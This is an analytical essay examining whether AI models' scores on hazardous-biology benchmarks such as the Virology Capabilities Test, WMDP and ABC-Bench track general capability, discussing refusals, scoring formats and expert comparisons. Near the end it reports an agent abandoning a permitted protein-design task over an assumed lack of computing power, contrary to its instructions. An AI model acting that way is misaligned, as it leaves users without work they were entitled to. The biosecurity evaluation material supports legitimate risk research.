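The ECI assumes that a single number can describe a model. Ho and colleagues chose this assumption for simplicity, knowing it isn't strictly true, but it works quite well. The formula accounted for an average of 81% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 40 scores, and 71% on those with more than 25.

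Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes a check that does not rely on the logistic formula. It uses principal component analysis, as Ren and colleagues did, but on newer benchmarks. One component again dominated, explaining about half of the variance, compared with 70.8% in Ren and colleagues' analysis. GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry, had the largest weight in that component. The lower share does not necessarily mean that abilities have become less correlated, because the newer tests are more varied and Epoch AI had to estimate scores for the tests that many models had not taken.

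A simpler analysis compares the benchmarks two at a time. Across 15 benchmarks, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73. The benchmarks fell into four categories: mathematics, coding, reasoning and other. The median was 0.79 for two benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for two in different categories. A model's rank on a mathematics test therefore predicts its rank in coding almost as well as it predicts its rank on another mathematics test.

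None of the four categories was biology. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* describes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, but not for biology. Biology scores probably also follow general capability, since most other scores do, but these findings do not measure that link.

### SecureBio's biology index

SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that tests AI models, publishes the closest equivalent to the ECI for hazardous biology, the Bio Capabilities Index (BCI). It calculates the BCI by the same method as the ECI, but uses benchmarks relevant to biosecurity, covering tasks such as solving laboratory problems and writing code for laboratory machines. Its public dashboard includes the BCI and results for models from nine companies over more than three years.

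SecureBio's essay *Preparing for the "Bio Mythos" Moment* reports a clear rise in BCI scores over successive generations of models. Some newer models score lower than older ones in the same family. SecureBio attributes this to safeguards that make the newer models refuse risky biology questions, and considers the overall trend unaffected. It also argues from the relationship between models' cyber and biological capabilities that biology will follow the same course as cyber.

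This extends the evidence well beyond the open models of 2024. But a rise over time is weaker evidence than a comparison across models. General capability rose during the same years, but so did spending on AI and the number of people using it, and rising biology scores would correlate with all three. Neither SecureBio nor Epoch AI appears to have published a correlation between the BCI and the ECI.

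If someone did calculate one, it would probably be high, but that alone would not show much. A better test would be whether, among models released within a few months of each other, those with a higher ECI also have a higher BCI. Comparing how fast the two indices rise would not help, because the size of a point on each is arbitrary.

### What raises and lowers the correlation

Putting old and new models together can produce a strong correlation even when two tests have little in common. In this invented example, four models from 2023 and four from 2026 take tests A and B, and 1 is the lowest rank:

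| | 2023 models | 2026 models |
|---|---|---|
| Rank on test A | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 5, 6, 7, 8 |
| Rank on test B | 2, 4, 1, 3 | 6, 8, 5, 7 |

The correlation is 0 among the 2023 models and also among the 2026 models, so test A would not help a buyer predict which of two models from the same year does better on test B. But for all eight models together, Σd² = 20 and ρ = 1 − 120/504, or about 0.76. This correlation arises entirely because every newer model beats every older one on both tests.

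That correlation is slightly higher than the median of 0.73 that Epoch AI found between real benchmarks. The real correlations may reflect more than differences between generations, but the example shows that a correlation this high could arise even if benchmark scores were unrelated among models of the same generation. Epoch AI gives the same warning. Its results for one benchmark run from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025, and models that far apart will rank the same way on almost any test. Its results for another benchmark include only models released since December 2024, whose rankings can differ more from test to test.

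This problem affects Ren and colleagues' result less, because their models all came out within about a year. But their largest model had 360 times as many parameters as their smallest, which creates a similar problem. It would be surprising if a model with half a billion parameters knew as much biology as one with 180 billion. The overall correlation mostly reflects large differences like this, and would probably be weaker among the ten most capable models alone. Developers and governments usually need to compare models with similar capabilities.

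The correlation also depends on the choice of general score. Any single test has quirks, such as badly worded questions or a topic that was common in some models' training data. A composite averages out many of these quirks, so tests correlate more strongly with it than with each other. Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.73 between single benchmarks and 0.90 between a benchmark and the ECI, though the second figure is higher partly because the ECI includes the benchmarks.

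The size of this effect can be estimated. If any two tests have a correlation of r, a test outside a composite of k such tests should have a correlation with it of about

r√k / √(1 + (k − 1)r)

For Ren and colleagues' 12 tests, with an average correlation of 0.675, this comes to about 0.81. WMDP biology's correlation of 0.875 is slightly higher, but the difference is well within the margin of error. Hazardous biology was therefore linked to general capability about as strongly as the general tests were linked to each other. If the researchers had compared WMDP biology with a single general test, they would probably have found a correlation nearer 0.7.

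Refusals can lower the correlation between hazardous biology scores and general capability, because a capable but cautious model scores low if testers count refused questions as wrong. In April 2026, SecureBio tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, where it scored 64.7% and refused almost no questions. The older GPT-5.4 refused 35% of the questions, so it could not have scored above 65% even if it had answered the rest correctly. Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90% and could not have reached 10%.

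SecureBio therefore also calculates refusal-corrected scores, which cover only the questions a model answered. Both older models scored higher than GPT-5.5 on this measure. The correction can introduce its own distortion, because the questions a model refuses may be harder or easier than those it answers. Opus 4's corrected score is based on less than a tenth of the test.

On World Class Biology, a test of rare specialist knowledge, the newer GPT-5.5 scores slightly below GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 if refusals are excluded, but above them if refusals count as wrong. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 got 56.2% and 57.2% on the questions they answered, compared with 53.2% for GPT-5.5. Both older models refused about 16% of the questions, so counting refusals as wrong would lower their scores to about 47% and 48%.

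Refusal rates also differ between models. In SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, the least cautious model refused fewer than 10% of dangerous biology questions and the most cautious refused almost all. The strongest safeguards were in a few highly capable closed models. Raw scores therefore tend to understate biological knowledge especially for the most capable models, where a weaker correlation would be easiest to mistake for a sign that hazardous knowledge follows general capability less closely.

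A model can change even after its release. In SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026), an Anthropic model went from answering about 37% of harmless biology questions to about 57% in early November. Scores collected on different days may therefore differ because of safeguards alone.

Refusals probably had little effect on Ren and colleagues' result, because their method used the probabilities a model assigns to possible answers, which can be calculated whether or not the model would refuse in a conversation.

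Refusals do not explain every dip among the newest models. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), published on 2 December, gives scores corrected for refusals. The model improved modestly on two virology benchmarks but did worse on World Class Biology and on a test of molecular biology methods. SecureBio saw no distinct step change in biological capability. The broad rise in scores over several years is well supported, but a new release won't necessarily be better at every kind of biology.

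### "Deep" and "contingent" explanations

Even a perfect correlation would not explain why biology scores rise with other scores. Epoch AI's essay on "Claudiness" describes two possible explanations. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs how well a model does at seemingly unrelated tasks. Developers can improve a model only by raising that ability, which makes the model better at everything. In the "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities that developers have to improve individually. Scores rise together because customers want models that can do many things, so developers fund work on all these abilities at once.

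AlphaGo played the board game Go better than any human but could do nothing else. By contrast, early language models learned to predict the next piece of text on ordinary web pages and then beat specialised programs at many language tasks.

The deep explanation predicts that a company trying only to sell a better coding assistant would also make its model better at virology. Two models with the same general score would have nearly the same biology score, whatever their developers had set out to do. Scores on a new biology test that no developer had seen would follow general capability from the start. It would also be hard to build a highly capable model that was poor at biology.

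If the contingent explanation is right, models improve at biology because developers invest in it, for instance by buying scientific data or hiring biologists to write training tasks. If a company stopped doing this, its models' biology scores would stall while their coding continued to improve. Models with the same general score could differ widely in biology, and scores on an unfamiliar kind of biology task would lag until developers began to train for it. Developers could then keep a model's hazardous knowledge low partly by not paying for some of this data and training.

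Epoch AI sees a little evidence for the contingent side in the second-largest component of its benchmark data. Models that score high on it are good at carrying out multi-step tasks on a computer, but weaker at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest scorers were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, so Epoch AI calls the component "Claudiness". Ho and colleagues also found that Claude models did better than their general scores predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images. Anthropic has concentrated on coding, and its models did not become exceptional at mathematics as a result. But the component was only borderline significant, and Epoch AI does not regard it as very strong evidence. It gives more weight to the large sums developers spend on specialised training data, which would be odd if every ability improved without it.

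Ren and colleagues' findings suggest otherwise, at least for factual knowledge. The developers of small open models in 2023 and 2024 had little commercial reason to train them on biological hazards, yet the models' WMDP scores closely followed their general ability. Eight developers are unlikely to have each added this knowledge separately and in proportion to their models' other abilities.

Training data could explain this without a single deep ability. Larger models train on huge amounts of text, including a lot of biology, and can store more of what they read. More compute would then increase a model's knowledge of biology along with its knowledge of history and law, because the training text covers all three. Models would gain hazardous knowledge without anyone intending it, as the deep explanation predicts, but a developer could also keep much of it out by removing the relevant texts,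 which fits the contingent explanation. This seems the most plausible account of the WMDP result. It is less convincing for practical laboratory problems, where a model has to reason about an unfamiliar failure as well as remember facts.

Epoch AI suggests testing the two explanations with a benchmark that measures something unusual and that models have not seen in training. If scores on it still followed general capability, that would favour the deep explanation. But outsiders don't know what developers trained their models on, so they can't tell what would count as unusual. Published benchmarks are also a biased selection, because tests on which the best models do badly attract the most attention.

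Training two otherwise similar models, one with the biology texts and one without, is a more direct test than comparing finished models. It shows whether leaving out the texts lowers general ability as well as biology performance.

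## The Virology Capabilities Test and other comparisons with experts

The WMDP questions mainly test factual knowledge, whereas the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) poses practical laboratory problems. The reason a particular experiment failed may not appear in any document. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* lists the VCT among the three public benchmarks AI developers use most often to assess biological risk.

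### Writing the questions

Götting, Medeiros and colleagues, mostly from SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety, published the VCT in April 2025. SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* describes how they made it. They recruited virologists by email and at the annual meeting of the American Society of Virology. Recruits needed at least a year of graduate-level research experience, and on average they had almost six. Sixty-eight of them wrote more than 500 questions based on their own laboratory work. Each question describes an experiment, often with a picture, and the task is to work out what went wrong or what to do next.

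Other experts then reviewed and edited each question in a double-blind process. Next, the team removed any question that non-experts could answer with the help of a search engine. That left 322 questions, 221 with an image and 101 with text only.

The questions cover virology methods with dual-use potential and some closely related methods. The team left out general molecular and cell biology methods and a small amount of virology it considered too hazardous. Laboratories use all the remaining techniques every day for beneficial research.

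### All-or-nothing scoring

The headline scores come from a multiple-response format. Each question has several statements, and the model gets credit only if it selects all the correct ones and no incorrect ones.

This makes guessing much less effective than on an ordinary four-option test, where a guess is right a quarter of the time. If a question has five statements and a model judges each one correctly with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole question right with probability p⁵. Tossing a coin for each statement succeeds with probability 0.5⁵, or about 3%.

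Because an answer counts as correct only if every statement in the question is judged correctly, a low score can go with fairly good judgment. Virologists averaged only 22.1% on questions in their own specialties, but on five-statement questions someone could get that score by judging 74% of the statements correctly (0.74⁵ ≈ 0.22). The best model in the original study, OpenAI's o3, scored 43.8%, which corresponds to about 85% of statements, so a model can double the virologists' score without knowing twice as much virology. These percentages of statements are only illustrative, because the real questions vary in their number of statements and judgments about the same experiment tend to be right or wrong together.

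### "Better than 94% of virologists"

Each virologist declared their areas of expertise, and SecureBio gave them a set of questions from those areas to answer with internet access. This meant that a specialist in one kind of method did not lose points for being unfamiliar with another.

The virologists' 22.1% is an average over these tailored sets, while o3's 43.8% is its score on the whole test. For a fairer comparison, the researchers also scored o3 on each virologist's own set, and o3 outscored 94% of the virologists. For example, a virologist who got 5 of 20 questions right would count towards the 94% if o3 got 9 of the same 20. The 94% ranks o3 against the virologists but doesn't measure its accuracy, and o3 still got more than half of the whole test wrong.

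Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 37.6% and outscored 81% of the virologists. An October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33.6% and outscored 75% of them. The virologists' performance must have varied widely, because a quarter of them did at least as well as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose overall score was about 1.5 times the average for all the virologists.

Part of that spread may be luck, because a tailored set contains only some of the questions. If a virologist had a 22% chance of getting each of 20 questions right and a model had a 44% chance, with all answers independent, the virologist would outscore the model about one time in twenty. So the 6% of virologists whom o3 did not outscore were not necessarily better at virology than o3.

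The comparison may also have been somewhat unfair to the virologists, because the team removed questions that non-experts could answer by searching the web. This kept the test from measuring search skill, but it also removed the questions on which internet access would have helped the virologists most. The removal may have hurt the scores of models less, since they had already learned from thousands of scattered sources, so it could have widened the gap between virologists and models, though it's hard to say by how much.

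Experts taking tests like this also tend to lack the time and advice from colleagues that they would have at work, as in Zhang and colleagues' comparison. In SecureBio's account, a virologist recalls that doctoral students would show pictures of their cells to several colleagues who had experience with the technique.

SecureBio explains the models' lead by noting that the answer to each question is a consensus among a few virologists, which a single virologist is worse at finding than the researchers had expected. A model has learned from papers, online forums and patents by a great many specialists, so its answer may be closer to what a group of virologists would say. If so, beating individual virologists requires less ability than it seems to. But it would still matter in practice, because a beginner without experienced colleagues could get advice that resembles theirs. The result also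 supports Brent and McKelvey's argument that much of what people call tacit knowledge can be put into words, at least for diagnosing failures, though not necessarily for handling cells.

Gemini 1.5 Pro was the first model to beat the median virologist. Google released it in February 2024, more than a year before the test was published. SecureBio notes that this was well before the autumn of 2024, when reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, appeared. Gemini 1.5 Pro was a general model, so by early 2024 a developer could reach this level without building a specialised model for virology. Later that year, Peppin and colleagues still recommended that researchers concentrate on specialised models.

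According to the Center for AI Safety, all but one of the leading models tested in the study outscored the virologists' average score by the time it came out. xAI, one of the developers, added safeguards to its systems in response.

### When experts expected this to happen

A team is a more demanding comparison than an individual. *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) reports forecasts from 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and from 22 generalists, most of whom were chosen for their record in forecasting tournaments. One question was when an AI model would outperform the best of five teams of virologists on the VCT.

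Most participants did not expect a model to match the top team until after 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, o3 had already done so by April 2025, within months of the survey. SecureBio helped establish this result, and several people worked on both the forecasting study and the VCT, so it does not come from an independent group. But it partly answers the objection that the virologists in the original comparison had to work alone.

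Of the 46 experts, 78% had a doctorate and 59% reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology. They may have been so far off partly because they had little experience of what models could do. When SecureBio asked some of the virologists who had taken part in the VCT whether they used language models in their work, all said no, although almost all thought a model this good would make them much more productive.

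Part of the forecasting error may also have come from overestimating the human score. To predict when a model would beat a team of virologists on the VCT, participants had to estimate how well the virologists would do, and SecureBio itself had expected them to do better than they did. So the error of five years or more doesn't show that the models improved that much faster than the forecasters expected.

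The median expert in the study put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if a model matched the top team on the test. That fivefold increase is the experts' judgment of what such a result would imply, made when they thought it was years away. Some might lower their estimate on learning that models reached this level so early and no such epidemic followed, while others might conclude that the remaining barriers will fall faster than they had thought.

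### From o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra

SecureBio has continued to use the VCT, so scores on the same test can be compared across several generations of models. In April 2026 it spent a week testing a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which scored 52.0% and refused no questions. GPT-5.5 was the second model, after Gemini 3.1 Pro, to outscore every virologist who had taken the test. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61%, roughly three percentage points more than GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released earlier in the year.

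The last column of the table shows the accuracy per statement that would produce each score if every question had five statements.

| | VCT score | Accuracy per statement (illustrative) |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists, own specialties | 22.1% | 74% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 33.6% | 80% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.6% | 82% |
| o3 (April 2025) | 43.8% | 85% |
| GPT-5.5 (tested April 2026) | 52.0% | 88% |
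| GPT-6 Astra | about 58% | 90% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) | about 61% | 91% |

The scores for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra are corrected for refusals. They measure the models' capability rather than how much help a member of the public would get, since the tests used versions with some safeguards switched off. GPT-5.5 refused no questions, so a correction would not change its score. The original study's scores for o3 and the two older models are for the whole test.

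OpenAI's best score on the VCT rose by about 8 points in the year after o3 and by about 9 points in the next seven months, so progress has not slowed, at least in raw points. The improvement looks more gradual when measured by accuracy on individual statements, because all-or-nothing scoring turns a small gain on each statement into a larger gain on the whole question.

Scores reported as VCT scores are not always comparable with these. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares a new model, Beam, with others on only the 107 text questions from a 279-question version of the test, leaving out the 172 that need images. Experts scored 21.1% on the text questions, close to their average on the full test, but a model that is weak at interpreting images could score much higher on the text questions than on the full test.

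Cai (2025), a researcher at SecureBio, said in the talk *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals* that trends in biology seem to line up with those in other domains, so expectations about general capabilities probably apply to biology too. The VCT scores are consistent with this, but like the rise in the BCI, they don't show how closely biology performance follows general capability. Comparing two successive models from one developer tests this more precisely.

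### An uneven release

If biology scores followed general capability closely, a stronger model should do better on every biology test that still has room for improvement. GPT-6.2 Astra did not. Compared with GPT-6 Astra, SecureBio found these changes, all of them refusal-corrected:

| Test | What it covers | Change from GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| VCT | Practical virology, with images | Up about 3 points |
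| VCT-v2 | An updated version of the VCT | Up about 3 points |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | Laboratory work with certain human pathogens | Modest rise |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | Methods that any molecular biology laboratory needs | Fall |
| World Class Biology | Rare knowledge that only a few experts have | Fall |

The question format cannot explain this pattern. SecureBio modelled both the pathogen test and the molecular biology test on the VCT, and both use only text, but one score rose and the other fell. Scores had also diverged before, when GPT-5.5 set a record on the VCT in April but trailed several older models on World Class Biology. One of them, GPT-5.2 Pro, scored 63.2% on the questions it answered, 10 points more than GPT-5.5.

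Questions about rare facts may depend more on what a model has memorised, while laboratory problems also draw on reasoning, which developers have worked hard to improve. That would explain the falls on World Class Biology, but not the fall in molecular biology, where the questions are about everyday methods.

Small changes like these are also hard to interpret. Three points on the VCT amount to about ten questions. SecureBio runs each test at least ten times and gives GPT-5.5's score as 52.0% ± 0.3%, but a margin that narrow can only reflect differences between runs. With another 322 questions of the same kind, the score could easily have been several points higher or lower. Much of this uncertainty cancels out when two models answer the same questions, so GPT-6.2 Astra is probably slightly better on these questions, but it is less certain that it is better at virology in general. World Class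 Biology has only 96 questions, so a handful of them can move the score by several points.

The comparison also needs the change in the two models' general scores, but the usual tests are of little help because the earlier model was already near the maximum. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of that model, reported 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test, and 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test. Even a much more capable successor could gain at most two points on any of them. GPT-6 Astra's biology scores, by contrast, had plenty of room to rise.

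A proper comparison would use a composite such as the ECI, with enough hard tests to separate the two models. If the ECI rose clearly from one model to the next, the mixed biology results would show that biology can lag behind general capability. If the ECI barely changed, we would expect small rises and falls in biology scores even if biology followed general capability very closely. Without that comparison, the GPT-6.2 Astra results are evidence that scores on different kinds of biology do not rise together, but much weaker evidence about how biology relates to general capability.

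### Shortcuts and leaked questions

Models can sometimes find the right answer from the way a question is written. *ABCD*, a study of multiple-choice tests, made up questions and their four answer options from random words, then marked one option at random as correct. Guessing would give 25%, but several of the 13 leading open models tested scored above 95% because they had picked up on patterns in the test's format.

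The VCT's format protects better against guessing than against clues in the wording. Test writers may, for instance, make correct statements longer or more cautious than incorrect ones. If such clues let a model judge 70% of statements correctly, it would score about 17% on five-statement questions (0.7⁵) without knowing any virology, which is not far below the virologists' average. The virologists could have used the same clues, but models may be better at finding them.

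SecureBio designed VCT-v2 to be more resistant to shortcuts than the original test. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61% on both versions, and its lead over GPT-6 Astra was about the same on both. If it had relied heavily on shortcuts in the original, its score should have fallen on VCT-v2, unless the new questions are easier in some other way. This is some evidence that the latest scores don't depend heavily on shortcuts, but older models may have relied on them to a different degree.

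Leaked questions could also inflate scores, because a model that has seen a question and its answer in training can repeat the answer without being able to solve a similar problem. Leaks are unlikely to explain the 2025 results, because the virologists wrote the questions from their own experience and non-experts could not find the answers online. The risk grows the longer a test is in use, as people discuss and reuse its questions. High scores on other tests, especially those with private questions, would make both explanations less likely.

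### The UK AI Security Institute's tests

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, provides such a check. The institute, a government body, had by then tested more than 30 leading systems. It uses more than 280 private biology questions on subjects such as experiment design and laboratory techniques, and models have to write their own answers instead of choosing from a list. People with doctorates or equivalent professional experience set the expert baseline.

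| Test | Expert baseline | When a model first beat it | Best models by late 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology questions | 38% | Early 2024 | Up to 60% higher than experts |
| Troubleshooting questions, text | 44% | Mid-2024 | Almost 90% higher than experts |
| Troubleshooting questions with images, three tasks | 42%, 48% and 64% | Mid-2025 | Higher than experts |

The percentages in the last column are relative to the experts' scores. "Up to 60% higher" than 38% is a score of about 61%, and "almost 90% higher" than 44% is about 83%. In 2022, the models' biology score was 40% below the experts', or about 23%. In three years, models went from answering roughly a quarter of the biology questions correctly to answering three-fifths correctly.

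The institute also had models write protocols, or step-by-step instructions for laboratory procedures, and scored each protocol's feasibility from 1 to 10. A score below 5 meant that something essential was missing. Models first wrote feasible protocols in late 2024. To check the scores, the institute had people carry out some of the protocols in a laboratory, which showed that they could work.

These results make it unlikely that the models' lead on the VCT comes entirely from multiple-response shortcuts or leaked questions, since the institute's tests use a different format and private questions. But language models grade the written answers, and the institute acknowledges that it is still working on how to validate such grading. If the graders favour long, thorough answers, models will benefit more than busy experts will. The same tendency may have raised the scores for completeness in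 OpenAI's 2024 trial.

The two sets of results also differ on questions with images. On the VCT, where two-thirds of the questions have images, a model beat the median virologist in February 2024. On the institute's image questions, models remained far below the advice of a PhD student until mid-2025. The institute based its questions on problems a novice would have while following a protocol, such as recognising colonies in a dish or reading an instrument. Some of these may depend more on seeing the picture clearly than on knowing virology. The experts also scored much higher on the institute's questions than the virologists did on the VCT, so models needed a higher score to match them.

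The date when models overtake experts therefore depends on the questions as well as the models, and February 2024 does not mark the point when models became better than virologists at solving laboratory problems. But models improved on all three kinds of question in the table, and by the end of 2025 they had passed the experts on each.

### Questions that no longer separate models

Dev, Teague and colleagues compared models with experts on many published benchmarks in *Toward Comprehensive Benchmarking of the Biological Knowledge of Frontier Large Language Models*, a November 2025 paper for RAND. They found that leading models approached or exceeded expert level on tests of molecular biology, genetics and cloning.

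Earlier that year, Justen (2025) tested 27 models on eight biology benchmarks, ten times each, in *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*. The models came from major developers and were released between November 2022 and April 2025. Over that period, the best score on the VCT's text questions rose more than fourfold, and o3 scored about twice as high as expert virologists. Justen also worked on the VCT, but most of the other benchmarks came from different groups.

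To put the benchmarks on one scale, Justen calculated how much of the distance between the expert baseline and a perfect score a model had covered:

normalised score = (model's score − experts' score) / (1 − experts' score)

On a scale where 0 is the level of individual virologists and 1 is a perfect score, o3 gets (0.438 − 0.221) / (1 − 0.221), or about 0.28, on the full VCT. GPT-6.2 Astra, with 61%, gets about 0.5, so the best models are about halfway from expert level to a perfect score.

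Justen's own summary, also called *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*, reports that the top models outscored the experts on three of the tests without using tools: the VCT's text questions, the biology part of GPQA, and CloningScenarios, which has multi-step problems about copying DNA. Scores had also more than doubled on ProtocolQA, a test of finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. Scores on three older tests, including the biology part of WMDP, showed signs of saturation. WMDP biology scores had closely followed general capability among the models of 2024, but the test can no longer show whether the strongest models differ.

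A question that every model gets right, or that every model gets wrong, cannot separate stronger models from weaker ones. An average score can hide the fact that only some of a benchmark's questions have stopped being useful. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues at RAND, 2026) therefore examines individual tasks using item response theory, which treats each question much as the ECI treats a whole benchmark.

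Ellison and colleagues found that many tasks no longer distinguish between models, but a set of harder ones still does. Recent gains were concentrated in these harder tasks, which the researchers believe are more relevant to real-world risks. Averaging all the tasks would understate this progress, because the models have nothing left to gain on the easy ones. Comparing older and newer models only by their average could therefore make progress in biology seem to slow while general capability rises.

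A score of 61% on the VCT leaves room for improvement, but perhaps less than it appears. In the original study, SecureBio found a few questions on which models consistently disagreed with the experts' answer. Some of those answers may be wrong, in which case a model loses points for answering correctly. If one question in ten had a doubtful answer, a perfect virologist might score only 90%. Disputed answers become harder to settle as models improve, because the people who would judge them now score lower than the models.

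Newer tests are designed to be closer to scientists' work. For OpenAI's *LifeSciBench*, specialists wrote tasks that involve ambiguous or incomplete evidence, and graders compare the models' written answers with detailed criteria for each task. As on the VCT, though, a model gives only one response, which Cai regards as an important limit of the VCT. In a laboratory, a researcher would try the first suggestion, report what happened and ask again, so a model that can recover from a bad first answer may be more useful than its score suggests. SecureBio has therefore also built tests in which a model carries out a task with software tools and can change its approach after seeing the results.

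## Biology tasks carried out by AI agents

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it take actions, such as searching the web, writing and running code, opening files and operating other programs. It sees the result of each step before choosing the next, so if a program stops with an error, the agent can read the message, correct its code and try again.

Biologists also do much of their work with software. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, lists what users of specialised biological programs often have to do: pick the right program, type commands, format data, write scripts, interpret technical output and pass results from one program to the next. All of these except picking the program and interpreting its output are ordinary programming tasks. An agent that is good at those tasks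 can often operate a biological program by reading its documentation and experimenting, even without training on that program. The Frontier Model Forum notes that agents can therefore reduce the expertise people need without advancing biology itself.

A developer could improve a model's biology performance just by making it better at programming. If so, agents should do best on tasks that consist mostly of code, and many of their failures should come from mishandling files and programs rather than from a lack of biology knowledge.

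### ABC-Bench

*ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tested eight general models as agents. In one task, the agent designs short pieces of DNA that a manufacturer can make and a laboratory can join into a longer sequence. In another, it writes code for a laboratory robot that measures and mixes liquids. Each model attempted each task ten times, and a program scored the answers from 0 to 1, with partial credit.

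For comparison, the researchers recruited biologists with a PhD or equivalent experience, at least a year of laboratory work in molecular biology, and at least two years of Python programming. The biologists had up to five hours per task and could not use AI. Between 9 and 13 of them completed each task.

| | Designing DNA pieces | Programming the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.96 | 0.51 |
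| Claude Opus 4 | 0.71* | 0.93 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.70* | 1.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00* | 0.90 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.76 | 0.57 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| Biologists | 0.33 | 0.20 |

The scores leave out refusals, and an asterisk marks a model that refused at least half the time. Both tasks rely on well-documented methods. The remaining task, on screening DNA orders, has no published method. The four models that did not refuse most of the time scored between 0.39 and 0.78 on it, while the biologists scored 0.22.

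Every model beat the median biologist on every task for which it had a usable score. On the DNA design task, though, the median biologist's score was very low. The published averages and percentiles imply that one of the twelve biologists got full marks, four scored about 0.75, and the other seven scored zero or close to it. Kimi K2.5 scored 0.75, so it did about as well as most of the biologists who scored clearly above zero.

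The seven qualified biologists probably didn't all lack the necessary biological knowledge. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that an expert would normally design such pieces by hand or with a dedicated program, whereas the test framed the task as a coding problem. SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* adds that models outperformed the experts most consistently at coding. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that models understand molecular biology better than people with doctorates, and better evidence that programming skill can produce a high score on a biology task.

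Liu and colleagues also tested robot code in a laboratory, written by o4-mini-high, an OpenAI model from 2025. A human assistant gave the model photographs of the robot and the instructions for a commercial kit, and passed back any error messages. The model usually made mistakes in the robot's programming language but fixed each one after seeing the message. The robot joined the DNA correctly in all three attempts. The researchers attribute the lower success rate in the simulated version of the task to the model not always checking its own code there. The result shows that working code can replace some skilled handwork, but not that an agent could run a laboratory, because people still had to prepare the robot and verify the DNA.

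### An uneven profile

Liu and colleagues conclude that models can apply established methods at an expert level but are weaker at conceptual leaps. Three tasks are too few to establish this, because a task without a published method may also be harder in other ways. An OpenAI experiment also provides a counterexample. GPT-5 suggested changes to a harmless, standard procedure for copying DNA, and scientists carried out the experiments and reported the results to it. After several rounds, the procedure was more than 79 times as efficient, partly because of a mechanism that OpenAI describes as novel. Unlike the agents in ABC-Bench, GPT-5 could learn from real experiments, so a lack of feedback may limit models as much as a lack of published instructions.

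The two documented tasks rank the models differently, which suggests that scores on at least one of them don't closely follow general capability. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, came second at designing DNA pieces and last at programming the robot. Across all eight models, the rank correlation between the two tasks is about −0.3, although with so few models the true value could plausibly be anywhere from −0.8 to +0.5.

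The same pattern appears in successive models from one developer. Between Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.6, the robot score rose from 0.51 to 1.00 while the design score fell from 0.96 to 0.70. Between Opus 4 and Opus 4.6, the design score rose from 0.71 to 1.00 while the robot score fell from 0.93 to 0.90. Refusals and chance could explain both falls. Even so, someone who used only one of the two tasks could report rapid progress or none, depending on the task.

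Average performance over many biology tasks could still rise smoothly with general capability, but the average would depend on the mix of tasks. Scores on a benchmark of documented, code-based tasks would rise early and soon reach the ceiling, as two models' scores already have on the robot task, while scores on a benchmark of unfamiliar problems might rise later.

### Choosing and running biological programs

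Agents in ABC-Bench receive instructions on what to make and the software to do it. *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026), a RAND study published in June, tested whether agents can find suitable software themselves. The researchers gave 61 questions to seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Thirty-two questions asked which program performs a certain function. The other 29 described a biological goal, and the agent had to work out what kind of program it needed.

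Six of the seven models scored above 80% on the direct questions when choosing from a list of 53 programs, and they did only slightly worse without the list. Many scores fell to between 30% and 70% on the questions about goals. Refusals explain part of the drop, but models that answered nearly everything also did worse. Lee and colleagues caution that the two sets contained different questions, so the questions about goals may have been harder.

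Agents were then asked to operate two programs, one that predicts the effects of mutations and one that designs proteins. The tasks were basic, such as reproducing figures from a published paper or redesigning a harmless fluorescent protein. Most agents that agreed to try could do them, but not every time. Failures often came from a single data-handling mistake. Grok 4.3 often abandoned the protein-design task because it assumed the computer was not powerful enough, despite instructions to the contrary.

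Giving the agents more biological information did not reliably help, which fits the idea that operating the software was the main difficulty. But the most detailed instructions improved results on the fluorescent protein, so biological knowledge still mattered.

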